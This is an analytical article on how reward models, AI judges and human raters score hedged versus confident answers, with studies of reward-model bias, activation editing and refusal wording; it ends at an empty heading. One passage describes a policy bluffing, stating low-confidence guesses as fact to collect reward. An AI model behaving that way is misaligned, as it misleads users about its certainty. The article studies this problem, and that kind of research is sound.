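If readers take "I think" to mean 60% and a plain statement to mean 100%, the two are equally good for a claim with an 80% chance of being true, because 80% is halfway between them and the wording closer to the real probability is always better. This threshold therefore depends on how readers interpret the words. "Very likely", at 85%, is better than a plain statement for any claim with less than a 92.5% chance of being true. If readers took plain statements as 90% rather than 100%, "I think" would be better only below 75%.

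Subtracting the hedged loss from the plain loss gives 0.8 × (0.8 − p), which is linear in p, so the average benefit of always hedging across many questions depends only on the policy's overall accuracy. Suppose a policy has a 90% chance of being right on half its questions and a 40% chance on the other half. Its average loss is 0.35 if it always answers plainly, 0.23 if it always hedges, and 0.19 if it hedges only on the harder half. A developer who knew that the overall accuracy was 65% could pick the better fixed preference, which is always to hedge, but would still do worse than one who let the wording depend on the chance of being right on each question. Always hedging would also become the worse of the two fixed preferences once the policy's accuracy passed 80%.

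A tie label is also a fixed preference, because it sets the difference between the two versions at zero whatever the claim. For this hedge, zero is correct only at p = 0.8. The plain version is better by 0.08 at p = 0.9, and the hedged version is better by 0.32 at p = 0.4.

### Right and wrong answers, direct and hedged

Once someone has checked the answer, p is either 1 or 0, and the same formula gives four possible losses:

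1. Correct and direct: 0
2. Correct and hedged: 0.16
3. Wrong and hedged: 0.36
4. Wrong and direct: 1

The top and bottom of this ordering hold for every hedge, but the order of the middle two depends on the hedge. Ulmer and colleagues reported an average of 42% for "possible". At that confidence a right answer loses 0.34 and a wrong one only 0.18, so the Brier score would rank a wrong answer hedged with "possibly" above a right answer with the same hedge. This happens because 42% confidence implies that the answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, and the Brier score measures only how well the confidence matches the outcome, with no credit for finding the right answer. A developer who wants the four-way ordering to hold for every hedge has to add that credit separately.

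### OpenAI's ranking

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a ranking of this kind that also covers not answering. From best to worst, the version of 27 October 2025 lists a "confident right answer", a "hedged right answer", "no answer", a "hedged wrong answer" and a "confident wrong answer".

This ranks outcomes, but an unsure model can choose only whether to answer plainly, hedge or abstain. To guide that choice, the developer also has to decide how far apart the five outcomes are. Say they are worth 10, 8, 0, −4 and −20 points. Hedging then loses 2 points if the answer is right and gains 16 if it is wrong, so a plain answer scores better on average only when its chance of being right is above 89%. Below 33%, abstaining beats hedging. If a confident wrong answer scored −6 instead of −20, the order would be the same, but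 the plain answer would win from 50% upwards. In the reward scheme that Guo and colleagues used to train an "uncertain" marker, the threshold is about 57%. All of these schemes rank confident errors worst, but they would train noticeably different amounts of hedging.

OpenAI adds that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty, and that the model should use reasoning and tools to become more certain where it can. Its rule of thumb is to mention uncertainty when this would, or should, affect what the user does, considering the model's level of confidence and the harm a wrong answer could cause.

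The examples that accompany the rule grade similar hedges differently depending on the facts. One concerns MD5 hashes, 32-character codes that a program computes from a piece of text. Programming tutorials often print the hash of "hello", so a model may have memorised it. Giving that hash plainly is fully acceptable, and adding "If I remember correctly" is a minor issue. The hash of "gremlin" is much rarer, so the recommended response is to admit uncertainty and suggest a tool. Giving a wrong hash after "I believe it's" is a violation, and giving the same wrong hash without the hedge is a worse one.

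In another example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another, when no official reason has been given. OpenAI rejects a response that presents a motive as fact and one that says only that it's hard to say and all speculation. The approved response describes what reports suggest, uses "might" to introduce another possible motive, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. A reward model with a fixed preference for boldness would favour the first rejected response, and one with a fixed preference for caution might well favour the second.

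Abstaining doesn't have a fixed value either. On a hard mathematics problem, admitting failure after several attempts is a minor issue, as is a flawed solution that flags its doubtful assumption. Saying "This question is too hard for me" without attempting the problem is a violation, as is a confident wrong solution.

A fixed preference for hedging can be defensible within a narrow topic. For medical, legal and financial questions, the 2025 text asks for information rather than definitive advice, with a concise disclaimer or a suggestion to see a professional. If a user reports dizziness on standing up, the reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" (a sudden drop in blood pressure) is a violation, even though that condition is the typical cause. A chatbot that can't examine anyone will seldom be sure enough for a flat diagnosis, so a rule for the whole topic will usually give the right result.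 The chance of being correct varies less within the topic than across all questions, but the rule would fail for a medical question with a settled answer, such as which organ produces insulin.

OpenAI has since replaced the October 2025 version, so its ranking should be cited with that date. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models" and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version, dated 29 October 2026, which is organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update retires much of the detailed style guidance, but the honesty value covers being truthful about what the model is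 uncertain about.

What counts as "style" is open to dispute even in OpenAI's Model Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice, but objected that OpenAI had removed sections on curiosity and love of humanity under the heading of style. The spec also describes an aim, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

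### What a reward model can't see

All of this assumes that the scorer has access to p, or at least to whether the answer was right. But a reward model gets only a prompt and one response, which don't reveal calibration or honesty. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, so a single "probably" can't be well or badly calibrated.

Whether a hedge is honest depends on the policy that wrote it. Suppose two policies both write "I think the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932". A researcher then asks each policy the same question ten more times, and the first answers 1932 six times while the second does so all ten times. If that consistency is a fair measure of what each policy believes, the first policy's hedge is honest and the second's understates its confidence. The reward model has to give both responses the same score because their text is identical.

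A reward model can still estimate whether the claim is true and compare the wording with that estimate. Since the bridge did open in 1932, a reward model that knows this would prefer the unhedged version from both policies. One that doesn't might give a lower score to a confident answer even when the policy had good reason to be confident. In both cases the reward model judges the wording against its own knowledge, which may be quite different from the policy's.

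### When correctness can stand in for belief

Developers can often check whether an answer is right much more easily than they can find out what probability a policy assigns to it. Scoring by correctness instead works on average, provided that the score keeps the size of each loss. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, and loss is measured by squared error. If it hedges in a way that readers take as 60%, it loses 0.16 on each of the 60 right answers and 0.36 on each of the 40 wrong ones, or 24 in total. If it answers plainly, it loses nothing on the 60 right answers and 1 on each of the 40 wrong ones, or 40 in total. Hedging is better overall, although the plain answer wins 60 of the 100 individual comparisons.

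Each preference pair records one of those comparisons. Suppose a developer writes a plain and a hedged version of every answer, then labels the plain one better when the answer is right and the hedged one better when it is wrong. Each label agrees with the four-way ordering, and the plain version wins 60 of the 100 pairs. If the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, then under the Bradley–Terry formula it will learn to score plain answers higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and a policy trained on those scores will stop hedging.

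The crossing point has moved from 80% to 50% because a label records which version won but not by how much. Between those two figures, correctly labelled pairs would teach the policy to assert claims that it should hedge under the Brier score. A reward model that could recognise the right answers would not automatically solve this, because the labels still don't show that a missing hedge worsens the Brier score by 0.64 on a wrong answer, while an unnecessary hedge worsens it by 0.16 on a right answer.

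Errors in the labels shift the target as well. If a random 10% of labels are wrong, a claim with a 90% chance of being true is labeled "right" only 82% of the time, so 82% becomes the confidence with the lowest expected loss. Questions about taste or contested advice may have no correctness label.

Some uncertainty remains no matter how much information a policy has. For example, someone might ask whether two fair dice will add up to seven or more. The chance is 21 in 36, or 58%, so "probably" is as good an answer as any before the roll. If the dice then show nine, a correctness label ranks "certainly" above "probably", which penalizes an honest hedge because of the outcome of one roll. Correcting this would require a large number of rolls, scored by the size of the loss.

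The case for preferring the plain answer is stronger when the policy could have looked it up. If the policy hedges about the population of Paraguay, for example, a small penalty for hedged right answers can train it to check. But the policy can also avoid that penalty by dropping the hedge without checking. To prevent this, the developer has to penalise confident errors heavily enough that bluffing lowers the expected reward.

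A policy that bluffs by stating 40% guesses as fact will give a "confident right answer", the best outcome in OpenAI's 2025 ranking, four times in ten. Yet in the same document, OpenAI asks the model to be forthright about its confidence and counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a lie by omission. The two passages are compatible if the ranking applies to results and the honesty rule applies to conduct. But a correctness label on a single answer records only the result, so a lucky bluff gets the same credit as a well-founded answer.

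Wording that matches the policy's accuracy also differs from wording that matches its belief when the policy systematically misjudges itself. Suppose it gives the same answer 95% of the time on questions where it is right only 60% of the time. Training on correctness would push its wording towards 60%, which is what readers need, but the words would no longer report the policy's own confidence. People who learn that they are often wrong about a subject face the same problem, and they can explain both things: "I feel sure, but I'm often wrong about dates." Unless training also lowers the policy's internal confidence, the response will be well calibrated but won't report what the policy believes.

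A developer who cares about honesty in the narrower sense, meaning whether the policy misrepresents itself, needs evidence from the policy, such as the repeated answers that Liu and Cohan collected or a measurement of its internal activity. A policy can be consistent and still wrong, so correctness labels are the better guide to what readers should believe.

### Hedges take up the reader's time

Even a well-founded hedge makes a response longer, and too many can make the answer hard to find. In March 2026, OpenAI said user feedback had led it to update GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". That list includes both too much caution and too much assertion, so it is weak support for removing all hedges. But it does show that the Brier score leaves out something that matters to readers.

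A scoring rule can account for readers' impatience with hedges by adding a loss, k, for each one. In the example with the 60% hedge, the hedged version scores better only when p is below 0.8 − k/0.8. If k is 0.04, that threshold falls from 80% to 75%. For the plain version to score better at every p, k would have to reach 0.64, nearly two thirds of the penalty for a confident false statement. Readers' impatience is therefore a reason to hedge less often, but it would have to be extreme to rule out hedging altogether.

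A per-word penalty is more realistic. At 0.002 per word, the penalty for "probably" is almost zero, and the crossing point stays just under 80%. A 40-word disclaimer that conveyed the same 60% would incur a penalty of 0.08 and be worth including only below 70%. The complaint about clarity therefore applies mostly to long or repeated hedges, and a reward model that marked down every "probably" would address it poorly. Sometimes it is best to remove the claim along with the hedge. OpenAI's 2025 Spec advises leaving out a detail that is both uncertain and inessential.

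With a flat penalty of 0.01 per hedge and a free choice of hedges, the policy scores best by hedging only when (1 − p)² is more than 0.01, which means when p is below 90%. Above that it should state the claim without a hedge, so the rule is no longer strictly proper and a plain statement comes to mean "at least 90%". Readers can accept that convention for film trivia, but perhaps not for drug doses.

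Higher stakes call for more care, which a developer can build in by multiplying the whole Brier loss by the stakes. The best confidence to express among the available hedges is then still the real probability, but the reader's time counts for less. For example, if the loss is multiplied by ten and the penalty for a hedge stays at 0.04, the crossing point for the 60% hedge rises from 75% to 79.5%. Increasing only the penalty for wrong answers would instead teach the policy to understate its confidence in the high-stakes cases where a patient needs an accurate figure. If that penalty is five times as large, the best stated confidence for a claim with a 90% chance of being true falls to 64%.

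## How do reward models, AI judges and human raters treat expressed confidence?

In tests, most reward models gave hedged answers lower scores almost regardless of whether the answers were right. The most detailed evidence comes from Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*. They also tried to remove this preference against hedging from trained reward models, but this sometimes removed useful information too.

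### One hedge and five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models that anyone can download. Three come from the developer Skywork and share a training procedure but start from different language models. One of these, called Skywork-Llama here, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth, from the OpenAssistant project, dates from 2023 and is built on DeBERTa, an older language model.

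The questions came from four benchmarks with known answers: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers) and 18 tasks from BIG-bench (a varied collection). The researchers wrote each answer in two ways, as "The answer is …" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". They wanted a reward model that can answer a question to rank the responses in the four-way order from the previous section, with plain right answers at the top and plain wrong ones at the bottom.

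All five models broke the bottom half of this ordering, because they generally scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge. The last column of the table shows how much less often a right answer beat a wrong one when only the right one had the hedge.

| Reward model | How often a hedged wrong answer beat the same answer without the hedge (range over four benchmarks) | Drop in accuracy when the right answer had the hedge |
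|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama (8 billion parameters) | 1–10% | 27 points |
| Skywork-Qwen (8 billion) | 3–24% | 23 points |
| Skywork-Qwen (0.6 billion) | 2–10% | 31 points |
| Allen Institute (8 billion) | 6–63% | 23 points |
| DeBERTa | 27–39% | 9 points |

The average drop was 22.6 percentage points. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama preferred the hedged right answer to a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The one exception to the general pattern was the Allen Institute's model on PlausibleQA, which favoured hedged wrong answers in 63% of comparisons. DeBERTa had the smallest drop, but in a separate test on mathematics solutions of ordinary length, it chose the right one 49.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

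The reward model Skywork-Llama preferred unhedged answers, and this depended little on whether it could identify the right answer. Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether the model ranked the unhedged answers correctly. It scored the unhedged version of the right answer above the hedged version in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the benchmark, for questions it ranked correctly, and in 87% to 100% for the rest. The preference would be reasonable if it appeared only in the first group.

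### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues' remedy changes a reward model's activations, the list of numbers it computes for each response, without retraining the model. A final component, the reward head, converts the activations into a score. The activations can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. If hedging moves that point in roughly the same direction every time, subtracting the movement should remove hedging's effect on the score.

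To find the direction, the researchers set aside about 500 questions from each benchmark (1,172 from BIG-bench) and ran answers through the model with and without the hedge. They recorded the activations just before the reward head, averaged them for the hedged answers and for the plain ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaling the result to length 1 gives the direction p. For any new response with activations h, they then calculated

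h′ = h − α (p · h) p

and had the reward head score h′ instead of h. The product p · h measures how far the response lies along the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. At α = 1 nothing is left along p.

This is a gentler correction than a tie label. Most reward heads take a weighted sum of the activations. With such a head, fully removing p makes the average score difference between hedged and plain answers exactly zero on the examples used to find p, but individual pairs can still differ. Suppose hedging lowers the score by 5 points on answers the model classifies as right and by 3 points on those it classifies as wrong, with equal numbers of each. If hedging moves all of them equally far along p, removal raises each hedged answer's score by the average penalty, 4 points, relative to its plain version. Hedging then lowers the score of a right answer by 1 point and raises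 that of a wrong one by 1 point. Tie labels would push both differences towards zero.

The results resemble this example. After the general penalty for hedging was removed, the drop in accuracy from hedging the right answer almost disappeared, ranging from −3.6 to 1.8 points. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama now preferred the plain version of a right answer for 65% of the questions it could answer and 34% of those it couldn't. Its activations had apparently contained information about which answers should be hedged, but the penalty had outweighed it.

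The correction was far from perfect. On mathematics, the same two figures were 60% and 51%, so the wording still depended only weakly on the model's knowledge. The corrected model also preferred hedged wrong answers in 47% of the MMLU comparisons. This was much better than the original 2.4%, but full agreement with the ordering would be 100%.

Removing the direction left average accuracy at 70.1% on RewardBench 2, which includes chat and safety prompts as well as reasoning. It changed the preferred response in 257 comparisons, and Fein and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to rate the uncertainty in those responses from 1 to 10. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.3 and the others 2.4. The direction therefore captures more than one stock phrase, though the difference in ordinary responses is small.

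A further test supports the idea that each model represents this hedge along a single direction. A simple classifier could tell hedged from plain answers using the activations, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 1.00. After the researchers removed the direction that classifier had used, a new classifier scored only 0.52 to 0.56, close to chance.

### When the signal is part bias and part information

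In a second experiment, Fein and colleagues adapted a test that Leng and colleagues had published in 2025. They added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to the right answer to each question, and noted which version the reward model scored highest. They then measured how closely this choice correlated with whether the model could pick out the right answer by itself. A high correlation means that the model favours more confident labels on questions it gets right, while zero means that the two are unrelated.

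They found a direction for each of the three labels, made the directions perpendicular to avoid subtracting the same thing twice, and removed them at several strengths.

| Reward model | Original | Half removed (α = 0.5) | Fully removed (α = 1) | Over-removed (α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen (8 billion) | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen (0.6 billion) | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
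| Allen Institute | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Removing these directions completely more than doubled the correlation for the larger Skywork-Qwen model, but cut it by more than half for Skywork-Llama and the Allen Institute's model. The directions probably contain a general bias toward high confidence, which hides the model's information about a particular answer, but also part of that information. Where the bias dominates, removing the directions makes the model's choice of label more informative. The two Llama-based models already adjusted their preference to the information they had, and removing the directions eliminated much of that adjustment.

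Half removal was a better compromise for the Allen Institute's model. It made no measurable difference for Skywork-Llama, where the change of 0.003 was smaller than the margin of error. At α = 1.5 the subtraction overshot and reversed the signal, and the correlation fell almost to zero in all four newer models.

No single removal strength was best for every model, so developers have to choose one for each reward model by testing it on questions with known answers. General benchmarks may not be enough, because Skywork-Llama scored 89.4% on RewardBench 2 both with and without the confidence directions, even though removing them fully made its preferred labels much less informative.

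The same difficulty was worse for agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to an MMLU question that the Allen Institute's model could answer, the model favoured agreeing 50% of the time. Removing an "agreement" direction lowered this to 36%. But on questions the model couldn't answer, it also lowered the model's preference for agreeing with a correct suggestion, from 83% to 37%.

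Correcting a bias can go too far, as happened with length. Developers of the newer reward models had selected training data to avoid favouring long responses. The Allen Institute's model chose a correct mathematics solution over a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct one was concise, but only 56% when it was wordy. The older DeBERTa model, which favoured long responses, did much better with wordy solutions. Training a reward model not to favour confidence could similarly make it favour doubt.

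### What raters miss in confident text

Reward models learn from human judgments, so their lower scores for hedged answers may come partly from human raters. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that confident writing makes errors harder for raters to notice. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or "cautious, defensive and uncertain". Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 responses, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves.

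| Style of response | Crowdworkers reported factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The crowdworkers had been told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but checking takes effort, and a confident tone may make it seem unnecessary. The researchers' figures are less precise than they look, because a sample of 300 responses leaves only about 60 for each of the five styles, two of which varied the complexity of the language.

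Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality that raters perceived. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run either way, since a good answer may also seem more assertive. The instructions also changed the content of responses as well as their tone. Under the cautious instruction, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining responses tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction said it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin. Raters had good reason to mark that answer down regardless of its tone.

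Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same preference in four collections of preference pairs behind a reward model. They counted how often hedges and boosters (words like "certainly") appeared in preferred and rejected responses. Both were slightly more common in rejected responses. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of rejected responses and 4.5% of preferred ones, and boosters in 3.0% and 2.7%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They did not favor boosters either, so the appeal of the assertive responses in Hosking and colleagues' study probably came from a direct, knowledgeable manner instead.

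Zhou and colleagues describe the result as a human bias against uncertainty, but it could also reflect a preference for accuracy. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, hedged answers were wrong more often than plain ones. If the preference data had a similar pattern, raters who cared only about accuracy would also have chosen hedged responses less often. Distinguishing the two explanations would require pairs of responses that differ only in the hedge.

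The reward model trained on these data, the same DeBERTa model that Fein and colleagues later tested, had a much stronger preference than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?", each followed only by the opening words of a response, taken from 30 common phrases. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings predicts that people would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. This comparison is rough because the openings contained no answer, but a slight tendency in the data seems to have become a large penalty for hedging in the model.

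More than half of that gap also applied to boosters, so the model wasn't only penalising doubt. It may have penalised any phrase that delays the answer, or any comment speakers make about their own certainty. A developer who measured only hedges would have mistaken the whole gap for a bias against uncertainty.

### The cost that raters don't see

People who rate responses normally compare them once. They don't find out later that a confident answer was wrong, or have to decide whether to trust the same system again. Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when people do. Participants played a trivia game about capital cities, choosing for each question whether to rely on an AI agent called Marvin or look up the answer. In a preliminary round, where they saw only the openings of Marvin's responses, they relied on it nearly 90% of the time after a booster or a plain statement, and about 10%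 after a hedge. The result for plain statements supports treating them as close to certain, as in the examples of the previous section.

In the main game, participants learned after each decision whether Marvin had been right. When hedges always accompanied wrong answers and boosters right ones, participants made the correct decision 97% of the time. In another version, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 questions, and participants' accuracy was still only 86% in the later rounds, when its wording was reliable again. When Marvin instead hedged on five right answers, later accuracy was 98%. Each version had only 25 participants before the researchers excluded the lowest scorers, but the difference is large.

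Ulmer and colleagues review studies of conversations between people in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who had hedged held up better. A single comparison captures the initial persuasion but not the later loss of trust. Reward models trained on such comparisons will therefore tend to undervalue hedges, even if every rater answers honestly.

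### AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI judges in place of human raters. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER to test how AI judges respond to epistemic markers. In its main task, the judge gets a question, a reference answer and a response, and decides whether the response is correct. The 2,000 responses came from GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. GPT-4o added common hedges or boosters to them, and people corrected any that sounded unnatural.

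All five judges changed some verdicts when markers were added. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain but only 73.7% when they were hedged. For Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, the figure fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. Llama 3 70B's acceptance rate fell only 3 points and GPT-4 Turbo's rose slightly, so not every capable model shared GPT-4o's large drop. Boosters usually did much less harm than hedges.

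Hedges also raised GPT-4o's accuracy in rejecting GPT-4's wrong answers from 82.1% to 88.6%. This happened because GPT-4o rejected more hedged answers whether they were right or wrong, not because it got better at telling them apart.

In a second task, judges had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. When the correct response was the hedged one, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 93% to 88%, while Llama 3 8B's fell from 77% to 47%. Hedging could also change which of two models a judge preferred. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 59% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, its win rate fell to 23%.

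Nine people did the first task on a sample of 100 questions, with three people for each type of wording. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% with boosters and 87.0% with hedges. Hosking and colleagues gave their raters a different task, which may explain why their results seem to contradict these. The EMBER participants had the reference answer, so they could ignore the wording, whereas Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had to find errors themselves in longer texts. Confident wording may sway people more when the content is harder to check.

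Whether a judge should ignore hedges also depends on what it is assessing. A hedge doesn't affect whether an answer matches a reference, so the changed verdicts in EMBER's main task are errors. But it can affect which response is more useful or honest. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which covers ways to generate preference data, includes a prompt for judging whether a response's confidence "aligns with response correctness", with any unhedged answer counted as confident. A judge that gave the hedged and plain versions of an answer the same score would fail at this task. However, the prompt can only work if the judge knows whether the answer is right.

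### Newer judges and longer responses

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that starts with real preference pairs for open-ended requests. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the better response to sound less assertive and the worse one to sound more assertive. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, then checked whether the better response was still better, and 351 of the 500 pairs passed. The researchers counted how many of a judge's originally correct choices became wrong after the rewriting.

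General-purpose models did fairly well. The wording reversed 5.9% of correct choices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 10.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 11.6% for DeepSeek-R1, though it reversed 35.3% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models trained specifically as judges often did worse, with 43.8% for Selene and 68.4% for Prometheus. Specialised training can evidently make a judge more dependent on tone, perhaps because the training examples reward confident responses.

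The benchmark also covers seven reward models, including three from Fein and colleagues' study. Skywork-Llama reversed only 6.3% of its correct choices, the larger Skywork-Qwen 7.0% and the Allen Institute's model 20.7%. These rates seem surprisingly low for models that so consistently preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged ones, but the tests differ in how much else there is to score. In a long response, differences in detail, relevance and accuracy can outweigh a change of tone. In Fein and colleagues' short answers, the two versions of a wrong answer differ only in the hedge, so even a small preference decides the comparison.

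The filtering may also have lowered the figures. If assertive wording affects Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments too, it would have discarded some of the pairs in which the wording matters most. But some reversals would happen after any rewrite. Across all the biases in the benchmark, 288 of Skywork-Llama's correct choices became wrong and 243 wrong ones became correct, so chance may explain much of the change.

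Zhou, Huang and colleagues treat assertiveness as irrelevant to quality by definition. In their example, a judge compares "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9" with a plain, true statement, and should obviously choose the true one. But the definition would also cover an unjustified "undoubtedly" in an otherwise good medical answer, which a judge should count against the answer. JudgeBiasBench can show that tone sometimes outweighs quality, but not whether judges give justified confidence the right amount of credit.

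### Stock phrases and short answers

Most of these experiments used short questions with a single right answer. This makes errors easy to count but exaggerates the role of the wording. Fein and colleagues' hedge adds seven words to an answer that may have only four. Since several of their reward models penalise wordiness, part of the drop in scores could come from the added length rather than the expressed doubt. Comparing the hedge with a neutral opening of the same length would separate the two effects.

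The phrases can also be odd. One EMBER response reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", and another expresses doubt about whether 53 is the first prime number after 50. A judge might mark these down because a competent writer wouldn't phrase an answer that way. Hedges in real responses more often apply to one claim among many, as when a response is sure of a drug's well-established dose but unsure of its side effects. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that their study mostly covers tasks with verifiable answers, which many important tasks lack.

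The AI judges are also dated. EMBER's were current in 2024, and even the strongest in JudgeBiasBench are well behind those available to developers at the end of 2026. In both benchmarks, more capable general-purpose models tended to be less affected. Today's best judges may therefore do better, but GPT-4o's trouble with hedged answers is a reason to test this rather than assume it.

The experiments with added phrases also attached hedges whether or not the model that wrote the answer was unsure. A good scorer that doesn't know the answer could use a policy's own hedges as evidence. Testing that would require responses in which the policy chose where to hedge.

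## When does rewording a refusal change more than its tone?

A hedge mostly tells the reader how likely a claim is to be true, so a developer can check it against the facts. A refusal is more mixed, because its wording can combine pure tone with claims the user relies on and help the user loses if a rewriter removes it.

### Three layers of a refusal

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, divide refusals into three layers using ideas from pragmatics, the study of what people do by saying things. The first layer is whether the response delivers everything the user asked for, a recognisable part of it, or none of it. What the response says it will do doesn't matter here, because models sometimes write that they can't help and then help anyway.

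The second layer is the reason given for the refusal, if any. It may be a lack of ability ("I don't have access to live prices"), the model's own rules ("my guidelines don't allow this"), or the harm, illegality or wrongness of the request. The third layer is the phrasing, which covers whether the refusal is explicit and which of eleven additions it includes, such as apologies, hedges, sympathy, criticism of the request and offers of other help.

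Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models from six families, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 code the 3,200 responses. Two of the researchers also coded 100 responses by hand. GPT-5.5 matched their coding 95% of the time on the first layer and, for the refusals, 94% on the second. It was less reliable on a few of the additions, with 83% agreement on whether a refusal gave real alternative help.

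The models refused 77% of the time and complied at least partly 21% of the time. Safety filters blocked the remaining 2%. The refusals looked like this:

| Feature | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| Explicit, such as "I can't" or "I won't" | 90% |
| Reason: harm, ethics or law | 70% |
| Reason: none given | 23% |
| Reason: the model's rules | 6% |
| Reason: lack of ability | 1% |
| Offer to help with something else | 55% |
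| Actual help with something else | 39% |
| Hedge, such as "I don't think I can do this" | 0% |

People usually soften a refusal, but these models hardly did. Many of their refusals also called the request wrong, or told the user what a better person would do. This happened least with prompts about suicide and self-harm, but even there about 40% of refusals criticised the request. Li and colleagues contrast this with clinical guidance, which recommends a non-judgmental attitude towards people who may already feel ashamed.

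Refusal style has also changed quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while models from early 2026 did so in 0–4%. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%. A reward model trained on pairs from 2024 would therefore have learned from refusals quite unlike those that current models produce.

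### One refusal, reworded

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to read deleted messages on their husband's phone, and it replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

Removing "I'm sorry" from a refusal comes closest to changing only its tone, because the user still gets the same information and the same amount of help. When nearly every refusal opened with an apology, the apology gave users almost no information about their particular request. It may still affect how the rest of the refusal comes across. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that’*, analysed chatbot refusals and found that they tend to moralise despite their contrite openings, so an apology sometimes softens a rebuke.

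Changing "I can't" to "I won't" changes the factual claim a refusal makes, although Li and colleagues code both as explicit refusals, which makes sense for measuring directness. "I won't" reports a decision, while "I can't", taken literally, reports an inability, and the model may be able to write the instructions. English speakers also use "can't" for things they aren't allowed to do, as when a doctor says "I can't discuss another patient", so the phrase isn't always false. Without a reason, the user has to guess which meaning applies. A user who assumes inability may conclude that nobody can recover the messages, while one who assumes a decision may explain that the phone belonged to a husband who has died, and ask again.

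Changing the reason given for a refusal changes its content. "I don't know how phones store messages" would be false for any recent model. "My guidelines don't allow it" is a claim about the developer's rules, and "reading someone's messages without consent may be illegal" is a claim about the law, which the user can check. The three reasons also place responsibility on the model, an outside authority and the person asking, respectively.

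Real refusals often mix different kinds of reasons. In one exchange from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a report by the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, Claude Opus 4 declined to write material criticising a government. It said that the material could put individuals at risk and that such activities were outside its "appropriate role". A rewriter asked to make this more concise might keep only the reason about its role, and a protester would then no longer learn that the material might put someone in danger.

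Now suppose the chatbot adds, "If you need the messages for a divorce case, a lawyer can ask the court to order their disclosure." Deleting that sentence would leave the user worse off. "I'm happy to help with something else" helps much less, since most users know that already. Li and colleagues count these two kinds of sentence separately, and by their figures, trimming every refusal to its first sentence would remove actual help from about two in five of them.

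Criticism of the request is harder to classify as style or content. "Spying on your husband is a betrayal of his trust" gives the user no help and probably no new information. But it could make one user reconsider and another angry enough to keep rephrasing the request until it works. Sympathy can also imply criticism. When a prompt asked how to injure someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 urged the user to see a mental health professional if they had thoughts of harming others. The coding scheme counts this as sympathy, but it also suggests that something is wrong with the user. Li and colleagues studied only the responses, not their effects on people.

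### What users do after a refusal

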